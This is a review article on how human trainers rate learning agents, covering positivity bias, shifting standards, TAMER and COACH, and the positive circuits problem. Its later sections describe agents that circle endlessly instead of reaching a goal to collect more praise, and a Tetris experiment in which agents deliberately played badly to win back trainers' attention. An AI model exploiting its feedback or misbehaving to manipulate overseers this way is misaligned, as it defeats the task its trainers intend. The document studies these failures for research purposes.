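# How People Rate Learning Agents: Shifting Standards, Excess Praise and What a Learner Should Infer

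## What a rating of an agent's behaviour can mean

A person (the *trainer*) can teach a robot or a computer program (the *agent*) a task by watching it act and praising or scolding it. The trainer may press a key, move a slider or give a thumbs-up, and software turns the response into a number, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. Researchers call such a judgement of behaviour the agent has already shown *evaluative feedback*. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, count among the method's successes the control of a prosthetic arm and a program that learned how to interact in an online chat room from many users' feedback.

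Training an agent with human ratings is attractive because the trainer doesn't need to know how to program, or even how to do the task. But the learning algorithm depends on an assumption about what a rating measures, and for many algorithms the assumption is that it measures the quality of an action on a fixed scale. Studies since 2001 suggest that people do not rate that way. They praise more than they punish, they give less feedback as the agent learns, and they may judge the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before.

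In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes the reward before training starts, perhaps +5 for reaching a goal square and −1 for every forbidden square on the way. The same event earns the same reward on the first attempt and on the thousandth, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Trainers are less regular. Their feedback typically lags the event by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, according to a figure MacGlashan and colleagues cite, and on many steps they give none (*silence*). They are trying to convey a *target policy*, the way they want the agent to end up behaving, and rarely have a total in mind for it to maximise.

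Evaluative feedback also differs from showing the agent what to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by intent and classes demonstrations and corrections as instruction. Someone who shows a household robot where the glasses go has given it the answer. If they instead rate the robot's own attempt 2 out of 5, the robot learns only that the attempt was poor and must find a better one itself.

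A third alternative is to show a person two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better, the usual way of collecting human judgements for language models. Algorithms commonly connect such choices to a hidden score r through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The model predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and adding four points to both scores doesn't change that. A generous trainer can, however, inflate a single rating. Metz and colleagues classify ratings as absolute and comparisons as relative, but they grant that when a person watches one attempt after another, one could regard all the feedback as relative to earlier attempts. A trainer who gives a seemingly absolute rating can therefore be making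 a comparison.

### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has names for several quantities that a rating might measure. The *state* s is the agent's situation, such as the square where a virtual dog stands on a grid. An *action* a is something the agent can do in that state, such as step left. The *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s, and in each state these probabilities add up to 1.

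The *reward* at time t is a number that depends on the state, the action and the state that follows:

r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Rewards that come later may count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the learner gives to a reward one step later, so the total from now on is

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps is worth 7.29 now. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the later reward is worth nothing, and with γ = 1 it is worth the full 10.

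The *value* V of a state is the total that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this with an E for the expected, or average, result:

V(s) = E[G | s_0 = s]

The *action value* Q is the same expectation with the first action fixed. The agent takes action a, whether or not its policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy from then on:

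Q(s,a) = E[G | s_0 = s, a_0 = a]

The *advantage* is the gap between them, or how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

These quantities can differ for a single step. Suppose the dog is two steps from a goal worth +5, with γ = 0.9, and it steps towards the goal. The immediate reward is 0 because the dog hasn't reached the goal yet. If the dog is sure to take the second step, the action value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The advantage also depends on how often the dog usually takes the first step. If it does so half the time and otherwise earns nothing, the value of the starting square is 2.25 and the advantage is 4.5 − 2.25 = +2.25. If it does so every time, the value of the square is 4.5 and the advantage is 0, even though the action value is still 4.5.

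MacGlashan and colleagues note that once a policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage. A trainer whose ratings tracked advantage would therefore stop praising an optimal agent, even if the trainer weren't tired or bored.

### Two departures from a fixed scale

A trainer who rates on a fixed scale always gives the same number to the same quality of behaviour. People can depart from this in at least two ways.

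Ratings can show *reference dependence*, meaning that the trainer reports the difference between what the agent has just done and a *reference point*, the level of behaviour the trainer judges it against. This matters only when the reference point moves, because a fixed one shifts every rating by the same amount. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) gives the example of an agent searching for an object. Early on, a trainer may reward it for exploring at all, but later the trainer expects it to head for the target and gives the same exploration a lower rating.

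If the reference point follows the agent's own current behaviour, the feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that its value for the same state and action changes with the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues reported such a pattern among people who trained a virtual dog. The reference point can also shift for reasons unrelated to the agent's policy. For example, a trainer who has just watched a much better robot may rate this one lower.

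The idea of a reference point comes from the study of decisions. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) told one group of people that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and offered them either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. Of 70 people, 84% took the certain 500. A second group was told it had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of 68 people, 69% gambled. Both problems offer the same final sums, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value changes from a reference point rather than final wealth. They compared this to the way the same object feels hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand has adapted to. The reference point is usually what a person has now, but it can also be what the person expected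 or hoped for. An entrepreneur who loses less in a slump than his competitors may count a small loss as a gain.

Prospect theory also includes *loss aversion*, the claim that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, but this does not necessarily apply to trainers. Kahneman and Tversky were describing people who choose between outcomes for themselves, whereas a trainer judges someone else's performance and may move the standard deliberately as a teaching method. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, and to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it afterwards. A trainer who does this can still treat a four-point improvement and a four-point decline as equal and opposite, so evidence of a moving reference point is not evidence of loss aversion.

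The other departure is *positivity bias*, a trainer's tendency to give more, or larger, positive feedback than the agent's behaviour warrants. The bias is hard to measure because it depends on how much praise the behaviour deserves. In one of the early trainer experiments, 69.8% of the feedback was positive, but that share would be warranted if the agent acted well about 70% of the time. An unbiased trainer would also praise a robot more often as it improved. Praise for plainly bad performance is better evidence of bias. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes a case from Knox and Stone's work in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing Tetris terribly.

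Psychologists also use "positivity bias" for a finding about how people learn from the results of their own choices. In such experiments, a person's estimate of an option moves towards each new result by a fraction called the learning rate. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, two groups of adults had higher learning rates when the option they had chosen turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse. That result is disputed. In the reanalysis *Learning From Success or Failure?*, the difference disappeared once the model let learning rates change over time. The finding concerns people who receive feedback and has no direct bearing on how generously people give it.

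### Three trainers, three behaviours

An agent's rating depends a lot on the trainer's method. For example, an agent might behave in three ways, with a true quality of 2 (bad), 6 (alright) and 10 (good). One trainer subtracts a fixed standard of 5 from the quality and reports the result. A lenient trainer does the same and then adds 4. A third trainer compares each attempt with the previous one.

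| Behaviour now | True quality | Fixed standard | Lenient | Compares: previous was bad | Compares: previous was alright | Compares: previous was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2 | −3 | +1 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Alright | 6 | +1 | +5 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Good | 10 | +5 | +9 | +8 | +4 | 0 |

A rating of +1 means "alright" from the fixed trainer and "bad" from the lenient one. The comparing trainer can give a 0 to any of the three behaviours.

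Leniency leaves the ranking intact, with good behaviour still rated above alright and alright above bad. But it makes the rating for bad behaviour positive, so an agent that repeats whatever earns a positive number will go on behaving badly. Leniency also distorts the total for an agent that adds up its feedback over many steps, because the extra four points arrive on every step and a longer route collects more of them. The learner also can't detect leniency from the ratings alone, because a strict trainer with a standard of 1 would produce the same +1, +5 and +9. To tell the two trainers apart, the learner needs some outside knowledge of what the behaviour deserved.

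The comparing trainer's ratings can lead a learner to rank behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose an agent's attempts are bad, alright, good, good and good. From the second attempt on, the ratings are +4, +4, 0 and 0. A learner that averages the ratings for each behaviour will give "alright" a 4 and "good" about 1.3, so it will go back to "alright". In this small example the mistake corrects itself, because going back earns a −4, which lowers the average for "alright" to 0. A learner that knew the trainer's method could have avoided the mistake by adding up the differences. Starting from 2 for "bad", its total would rise to 6 for "alright" and 10 for "good", then stay there.

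The comparing trainer's ratings also match the advantage on average, but only while the agent's habits stay the same. Suppose each attempt is a single action whose Q is its true quality, and the agent behaves badly or alright at random, each half the time. Its average quality is 4, so the advantage of an alright attempt is +2. The comparing trainer gives that attempt +4 when it follows a bad one and 0 when it follows an alright one, which also averages +2. If the agent's habits change quickly, the previous attempt is a poor guide to its average behaviour.

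Algorithm designers interpret people's ratings in different ways, three of which Ji and Chen describe. TAMER, a method from 2009, treats a rating as a reward for one step, and the agent picks the action it predicts will earn the highest rating right away. GUIDE, a more recent method, also treats ratings as rewards, but they arrive throughout the task and the agent should accumulate them. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats a rating as an advantage. A rating of +4 then means that the agent should take this action more often than it does now, and the praise should fade as it does so. Other methods ignore the size of the number and treat praise as evidence that the action belongs to the target policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also distinguishes between signals that add to a reward, signals that replace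 it, and guidance that is not a reward.

These methods could all receive the same +4 for the same acceptable attempt, but each would change the agent's behaviour differently. Which quantity should the learner take the rating to represent?

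## The first trainer studies: more praise than punishment, and less feedback over time

Many of the first programs that learned from people's praise treated it as ordinary reward, as if it came from the environment. Researchers then began to notice how the trainers behaved. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-only chat world laid out as a mansion. From May 2000, Cobot acted unprompted every few minutes. It had nine possible actions, such as introducing two users to each other, quoting a sentence from the sports section of the *Boston Globe*, or saying nothing. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The software also counted some of the chat world's ordinary gestures, treating a hug as mild approval and a spank as mild disapproval. Cobot learned separately from each user and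 combined what it had learned about the people in the room, so that a few enthusiasts couldn't dominate its behaviour.

In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users responded to 3,171 of them, or about 5%.

Isbell and colleagues found that average reward, the usual measure of a reinforcement learning agent, was inadequate for Cobot. Users got used to its behaviour or bored with it, and satisfied users tended to stop giving both rewards and punishments. Cobot learned suitable behaviour for the users who consistently rewarded some actions and punished others. But once a user stopped giving feedback, nobody could tell from the reward data whether that user was content or bored. An algorithm that counts silence as a reward of zero would score a contented user's silence below the praise that came before it.

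### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether human trainers' feedback has the properties that a standard algorithm assumes. In the computer game used for the experiment, Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. It must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earn the robot −1 and send it back to the start.

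The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the action value Q for every state and action. After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Thomaz and colleagues set the step size α to 0.3 and the discount factor γ to 0.75. If every estimate starts at 0 and the trainer responds to an action with +1, the estimate for that action rises to 0.3.

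The 18 participants had varied experience of machine learning, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. They trained the robot with a mouse. Dragging up made a green bar for a positive message, dragging down made a red bar for a negative one, and releasing the button sent a value between −1 and +1. The robot did not wait for messages, and if several arrived during one action, only the last counted. Participants could also click on an object to say that a message was about that object. The algorithm ignored this information, which the researchers collected only to learn what people were trying to communicate. The researchers described the messages to participants as feedback and told them they could not give the robot commands. Participants trained for as long as they thought necessary, then earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake alone.

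All but one of the participants taught the robot the task. On average, 69.8% of a participant's messages were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that people were praising the robot because it was improving, so they looked at the first quarter of each session, well before it could do the task. Most participants were already praising it more than they punished it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) cites a 2008 account by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 participants did so.

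### Hints, encouragement and ignored punishment

Some of the praise was meant to guide the robot's next action rather than judge its past behaviour. Eight participants attached fewer than half of their object messages to the object the robot had last used, and in interviews many said they had clicked on an object to show the robot what to use next. The clearest cases were positive messages about a bowl or tray that was empty on the shelf. No correct sequence of steps gave a reason to praise it there, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted the message as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such hints.

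Q-learning had no way to use a hint. If the robot had just put the eggs down in the wrong place and the trainer praised the bowl to draw attention to it, the algorithm credited the praise to putting down the eggs. Hints also add to the count of positive messages even when the trainer isn't being lenient. It's unclear how much of the 69.8% they explain, because a hint sent without clicking on an object looks the same as praise. Many participants tried object messages at first but stopped after noticing that the messages had no special effect.

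People may resort to hints because they don't want to teach by feedback alone. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which people could teach a simulated pupil by demonstration, example and feedback, and could also test it. Nobody used feedback alone, and 58% of those who gave feedback did so only after a test.

Participants in Sophie's Kitchen may also have been trying to encourage the robot. Several said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. If encouragement explained the whole surplus of praise, the surplus should disappear when people think nothing is learning from them. One of Knox and colleagues' experiments allows a rough check of this.

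In this critique experiment, undergraduates at the University of Texas watched a program play Tetris and rated where it put each piece. They had one key for positive feedback and one for negative, and repeated presses strengthened the rating up to +4 or −4. Twenty-seven knew the agent was learning from their ratings. Another 30 believed they were critiquing a recording, although their ratings trained an agent too. The researchers saved a version of the agent after every 80 pieces and later tested each version over 20 games.

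The teachers and critics hardly differed. The data favoured "no difference" over a difference by a factor of 4.7 for how often people gave feedback and 4.3 for how well the agents learned to play. Some of the researchers had expected the teachers to put in less effort once the agent played reasonably well, which would leave the critics with better agents. Others had expected the teachers to pay more attention and do better. Both groups gave more positive than negative feedback, even though the critics thought they had no pupil to motivate.

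This counts against encouragement as the full explanation, though not decisively. Knox and colleagues compared how often the groups gave feedback, not how positive it was, so encouragement could still have added to the teachers' praise. People may also encourage a robot in a recording. In the pilot study *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, participants rated recorded attempts by a robot arm, and some still cheered it on or said it was trying its best.

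Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that trainers gave up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing. When a trainer scolds a Q-learning agent, the agent lowers its estimate of the last action's value, but this may not affect its behaviour until it next reaches the same state, so the robot seems to have ignored the feedback. They therefore made the robot undo its last action after negative feedback wherever possible. For example, it would put down an object it had just picked up, or turn back to where it had been facing. Negative feedback then both lowered the estimate for the last action and determined what the robot did next.

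In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes follow-up studies with 200 people, Thomaz (2006) concludes that interpreting positive and negative feedback differently can make learning more efficient and robust. This supports having a robot respond to punishment by undoing its mistake. But better learning doesn't show that trainers had been avoiding punishment because it seemed useless. Testing that would require comparing how often people punish robots that do and don't undo their mistakes.

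There is better evidence that trainers respond to what the learner appears to be doing. In another version of the game, the robot looked back and forth between objects when it had several equally good options. Thomaz found that people then gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it wasn't. The surplus of praise can also disappear with a different agent. Knox and Stone found that most trainers gave mostly negative feedback when the agent weighted distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones.

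### Do satisfied trainers go quiet?

Feedback rose during training in Sophie's Kitchen, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall because of the Cobot results. Participants sent an average of 0.77 messages per action, and the rate climbed over the first three quarters of the session, until many were sending about one message per action or more. The researchers attribute the rise to participants' changing view of the learner. Q-learning agents tend to improve in jumps, because the benefit of one attempt often shows only after a restart. Participants said they eventually realised that their feedback was helping even when the robot didn't react, and that they gave more of it from then on.

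The robot's own improvement could produce the same rise. Suppose a trainer responds to every good action but to only a third of the bad ones. If 40 of every 100 actions are good, the trainer sends 60 messages. Once 70 are good, the trainer sends 80, without having changed how they teach.

The rise in Sophie's Kitchen is consistent with what happened with Cobot, because satisfied trainers had different options in the two settings. In Sophie's Kitchen they could end the session and collect their money, so they had little reason to keep watching in silence. This made the experiment poorly suited to detecting whether people give less feedback once they are satisfied. LambdaMOO's users had no session to end, and Cobot kept talking whether they responded or not.

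Knox and colleagues tested the link between an agent's performance and its trainer's attention more directly in a second Tetris study, the feedback-frequency experiment. They compared three groups:

- For 19 people, the agent always placed the piece where it predicted the highest rating.
- For 30 people, the agent played worse when its trainer's feedback became less frequent.
- For another 30 people, the agent played worse when a different trainer's feedback became less frequent, so its bad moves had no connection to its own trainer's silence.

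The software measured how often the trainer gave feedback, using a running average in which each step counted a fifth as much as the one after it. If a trainer had responded to every piece, one step without feedback would cut the measure from 1 to 0.2, and a second would cut it to 0.04. When the measure was low, the agent was more likely to choose a placement it expected the trainer to dislike, sometimes the worst one available. The researchers hoped that this misbehaviour would win back the trainer's attention and that the extra feedback would improve the agent's play.

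Across all participants, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The agents that never misbehaved on purpose learned to play better than those in either of the other groups (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines a game, because deliberate misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. This left 16 people with the well-behaved agent and ten in each of the other groups. In this subset, trainers whose silence triggered the misbehaviour gave more feedback than those with the well-behaved agent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

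Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention. The evidence is weak because the effect appeared only in a small subset that they selected by how well the training had gone, which undoes the random assignment. If the effect is real, it fits the report that satisfied users stopped responding to Cobot, but it wouldn't explain why a trainer gives less feedback when an agent plays well. The trainer might be content or bored, or might have come to expect good play.

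How often trainers stay silent also depends on their instructions. In the critique experiment, people were asked to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. For the feedback-frequency experiment, Knox and colleagues instead asked people to press a key if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent. People with the ordinary agent in that experiment gave less feedback than the teachers in the critique experiment. The two groups were recruited separately, so other differences may have contributed, but a learner that interprets silence should probably account for the trainer's instructions.

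### How much praise did the agents deserve?

A surplus of praise doesn't have to come from leniency, even when the agent is usually wrong. Let g be the share of the agent's actions that are good, and suppose the trainer never misjudges one. The trainer praises a fraction p of the good actions and punishes a fraction q of the bad ones, staying silent otherwise. The share of feedback that is positive is then

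gp / (gp + (1 − g)q)

The trainer who responds to every good action and a third of the bad ones has p = 1 and q = 1/3. When only 40% of the actions are good, 67% of this trainer's feedback is positive, close to the average in Sophie's Kitchen, even though the trainer praises only good actions. The feedback looks generous because the trainer usually stays silent about bad actions instead of punishing them. A learner that treats silence as neutral would miss most of the trainer's negative judgments.

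The first-quarter count from Sophie's Kitchen rules out the possibility that the surplus of praise came only after the robot had mastered the task. But a robot that can't yet bake a cake may still do many sensible things, such as picking up the flour, and the trainer may be praising those.

Knox and Stone counted feedback from 46 trainers in two earlier experiments. Twenty-seven had taught a Tetris agent in the critique experiment, so their feedback is not new evidence. The other 19 had taught an agent to drive a simulated car back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. For 45 of the 46 trainers, the total of their positive ratings was larger than the total of their negative ratings. The totals were equal for the remaining trainer, who had taught the car agent.

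Many of the Tetris agents may have deserved their praise. In the feedback-frequency experiment, which used a similar agent, 47 of 79 agents were clearing more than 100 lines a game by the ninth test, while 23 cleared one at most. The more telling cases are eight Tetris trainers in the pooled count whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, and in many cases averaged less than one. All eight had still given more positive feedback than negative. (The 17% that *UWU* gives for this case matches eight of the whole 46. Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers is 30%.)

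These eight trainers show that people can praise an agent more than they punish it even when it is failing badly. They are less useful for estimating how common this is, because their feedback also shaped the agents. A trainer who praises careless placements may produce a bad player, in which case selecting the worst agents would also select the most careless trainers. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing everyone behaviour that doesn't depend on their ratings.

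The 2025 pilot study in *UWU* comes close to that. Its 14 participants watched a robot arm try to pick up a soft toy and put it in a goal area, and pressed "p" or "n" throughout each recording. They rated four recordings of a robot with a cute face and four of one with a plainer face. In each set, two attempts succeeded or nearly did, and two clearly failed. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plainer one. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.061), so the study is only weak evidence that cuteness increases praise.

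The surplus of praise for both faces is more interesting, because the robot couldn't improve in response to praise and half of its attempts failed. But it isn't a clean measure of bias, because participants rated the robot as it went along, and a failed attempt can contain several competent movements. Averaging ratios also gives generous people a lot of weight. If one person gives ten positive ratings for each negative one and another does the reverse, their ratios average about 5, even if the two gave equal numbers of positive and negative ratings in total.

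*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) tested a spoken version of the task. Its 14 teachers could say only "yes" and "no" while an agent on a grid had to take a nut to a squirrel and avoid three bombs. The agent was really another participant with a keyboard, who could hear the teacher but didn't know the task or see the objects. As a group, the teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no". Individually, five teachers did so, and the other nine showed no significant imbalance.

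That is a more modest result than 45 of 46, but Knox and Stone counted anyone whose positive total was larger than their negative total, while Knierim and colleagues required each person's surplus to be statistically significant. Even a significant surplus doesn't establish leniency, since a human controller who follows the teacher's voice may well move in the right direction more than half the time. The researchers also asked the teachers to speak as if to a two-year-old, which could have encouraged praise.

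The recordings also showed differences in loudness, which key presses can hide. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "yes" and "no" at significantly different volumes, and "no" was generally louder. Someone who says "no" rarely but loudly may not be as positive overall as a count suggests, and a learner that turns every "yes" into +1 and every "no" into −1 loses that information. However, loudness was not a reliable measure of how good or bad an action was. Knierim and colleagues compared it with the advantage of each action, calculated for an agent that otherwise behaves optimally. They found a significant correlation in only three teachers, one of them in the opposite direction from the other two, and none across the group.

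## 2009 to 2015: why a learner that maximises praise can avoid its goal

Whether excess praise harms a learner depends largely on how far ahead the learner looks. An agent that considers only the next rating can often learn from a generous trainer. An agent that adds up all the praise it expects may collect more by never finishing its task, and if so, it will learn to avoid the goal.

### TAMER: ratings as labels

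An agent trained with TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", considers only the next rating. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based this design on a difference between human feedback and programmed reward. A programmed reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, so an ordinary learner has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. An attentive trainer can do this for the agent. Someone who sees a Tetris piece leave an awkward gap knows it will cause trouble later and can scold the agent straight away. Because the rating already reflects the long-term effects, the agent can treat it as a label for what it has just done.

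The algorithm first has to match each rating to an action. This was easy in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. But in mountain car, a simulated driving task between two hills, the agent acted every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over several recent steps, giving each step a share equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

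For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Next, the algorithm fits a model that predicts the trainer's rating for any state and action. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features f, such as how a placement changes the Tetris board:

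Ĥ(s,a) = w · f(s,a)

When a rating h arrives, the algorithm compares it with the prediction and moves the weights w part of the way towards closing the gap:

w ← w + α(h − Ĥ)f

If the rating covers several steps, f is the sum of their features, each multiplied by that step's share of the credit. In the simplest case, with one step and a single feature equal to 1, a prediction of 0.2 and a rating of +1 leave a gap of 0.8. With a step size α of 0.2, the new prediction is 0.36. This is ordinary regression, like predicting house prices from floor area. The 2009 algorithm skips the update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be inattentive or already satisfied.

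The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't need to try random actions as long as the trainer punishes bad ones, because each punishment lowers that action's prediction until another action's is higher. But if every prediction starts at 0 and a lenient trainer praises a mediocre action, the agent will tend to repeat it instead of trying something better.

TAMER chooses actions as a reinforcement learning agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 would. When γ = 0, every term of the discounted total after the first is zero, so the predicted rating is the action value. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call an agent myopic when γ is close to 0 and farsighted when it is close to 1.

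A myopic agent is partly protected against leniency, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change which action is best. The agent's model doesn't have to predict the ratings accurately, as long as it ranks the actions in the right order.

Human feedback helped most at the start of training in both Tetris and mountain car. Nine people trained Tetris agents with TAMER, and by the third game their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The strongest competing methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they had learned almost nothing after 100 games. In mountain car, agents trained by 19 people did better over the first five attempts than a standard algorithm tuned for performance over 20 attempts, but the algorithm then caught up.

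Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. So a trainer may stop giving feedback because the agent seems to have reached its limit, rather than because the trainer is content or bored. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers expect more for the same rating as the agent improves. They had not tested this, but it was part of the reason they chose a model that keeps adjusting to new ratings.

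In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* compared earlier systems and found that all of them discounted human feedback more steeply than is usual for programmed rewards, where γ is rarely below 0.9. The systems' designers had not remarked on this. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie's Kitchen 0.75. A controller for a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead counted for about 13% of its value. Knox and Stone proposed that the surplus of praise explained why a low γ worked.

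### The positive circuits problem

Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor to a goal, and the attempt ends when it arrives. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and stays silent when the robot steps away. All of this praise is deserved, but the robot can alternate between stepping back and stepping forward indefinitely, earning an average of 0.5 per step.

If a loop earns c per step, its discounted total T is

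T = c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so T = c + γT. Solving for T gives

T = c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, the loop is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the robot is one step from the goal, going in earns +1 and ends the attempt, so a robot that maximises its total will turn back. To make it go in, the trainer would have to reward the last step with about 50 presses of a key worth +1. At γ = 0.9 it would take about five. At γ = 1 the loop's total grows without limit, so no finite reward is large enough. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, which is +1 for going forward and 0 for going back, so the robot walks into the goal.

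Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits problem*. Researchers who designed rewards by hand already knew that loops could trap an agent, but Knox and Stone connected the problem to how people give feedback. Nearly all of the 46 trainers in the earlier pooled count praised more than they punished, and trainers who do this are likely to leave at least one loop in the task with a positive total. The corridor trainer left one by ignoring mistakes, without praising any bad behaviour.

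Undeserved praise can also create a loop. Suppose a trainer gives −1 for every step of aimless wandering and +5 for the step into the goal, and γ is 0.9. For a robot beside the goal, going in is worth 5 and wandering for ever is worth −1 / 0.1 = −10. A more lenient trainer adds 2 to every rating, so going in is worth 7 and wandering for ever is worth 1 / 0.1 = 10. Both trainers rate the step into the goal six points above a step of wandering, but under the lenient trainer's ratings the best policy is to wander for ever.

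The reason is that the extra points stop when the attempt ends. If the trainer adds k to every rating, an attempt that ends after n steps gains

k(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = k(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

An attempt that never ends gains k / (1 − γ), which is more than a shorter attempt gains whenever k is positive and γ is above 0. A lenient trainer therefore makes long attempts more rewarding than short ones. A strict trainer has the opposite effect, because the agent loses less by finishing early when k is negative.

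In a task that never ends, every policy gains the same k / (1 − γ) for any γ below 1, so the order of the policies doesn't change. In the wandering example, both policies would gain 20. One possible remedy is therefore to treat reaching the goal as one more event in a continuing task, which doesn't require the trainer to change anything.

### Experiments with different discount factors

Knox and Stone kept the trainers' feedback fixed to isolate the effect of γ. They took the rating models that 19 people had produced while training mountain car agents with TAMER, and used each model's predictions as the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm learned for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 values of γ. Every attempt ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps.

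At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 attempts, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents did learn from the praise, since for every model the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many of the agents with γ = 1 drove well at first and then got abruptly worse as learning continued. The researchers watched five of them, and each one kept going round roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

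But these trainers had been teaching myopic agents and might have given a farsighted one different feedback. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and could press rapidly to give stronger feedback. The session ended after the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves. The researchers randomly assigned each trainer to an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

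The agents used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's model of the trainer's ratings but chooses actions differently. It uses *value iteration*, a method that works out the value of every state from the values of the states next to it:

V(s) ← max [R̂(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here R̂ is the predicted rating, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. The agent knew the layout of the grid and repeated this calculation for all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so it was nearly always following the best policy for its current model of the ratings. If it failed to reach the water, the cause was probably the quantity it was maximising.

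Success fell as γ rose. The reported group sizes and significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The success rate at γ = 0 differed significantly from the rates at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006).

The trainers' feedback also changed. The table shows how many trainers gave positive feedback that outweighed their negative feedback, and how many had a rating model with at least one positive circuit. The limits in the third column follow from the overall totals.

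| Discount factor | Trainers | Mostly positive feedback | At least one positive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | at least 7 | 8 |
| 0.99 or 1 | 14 | at most 6 | 10 |

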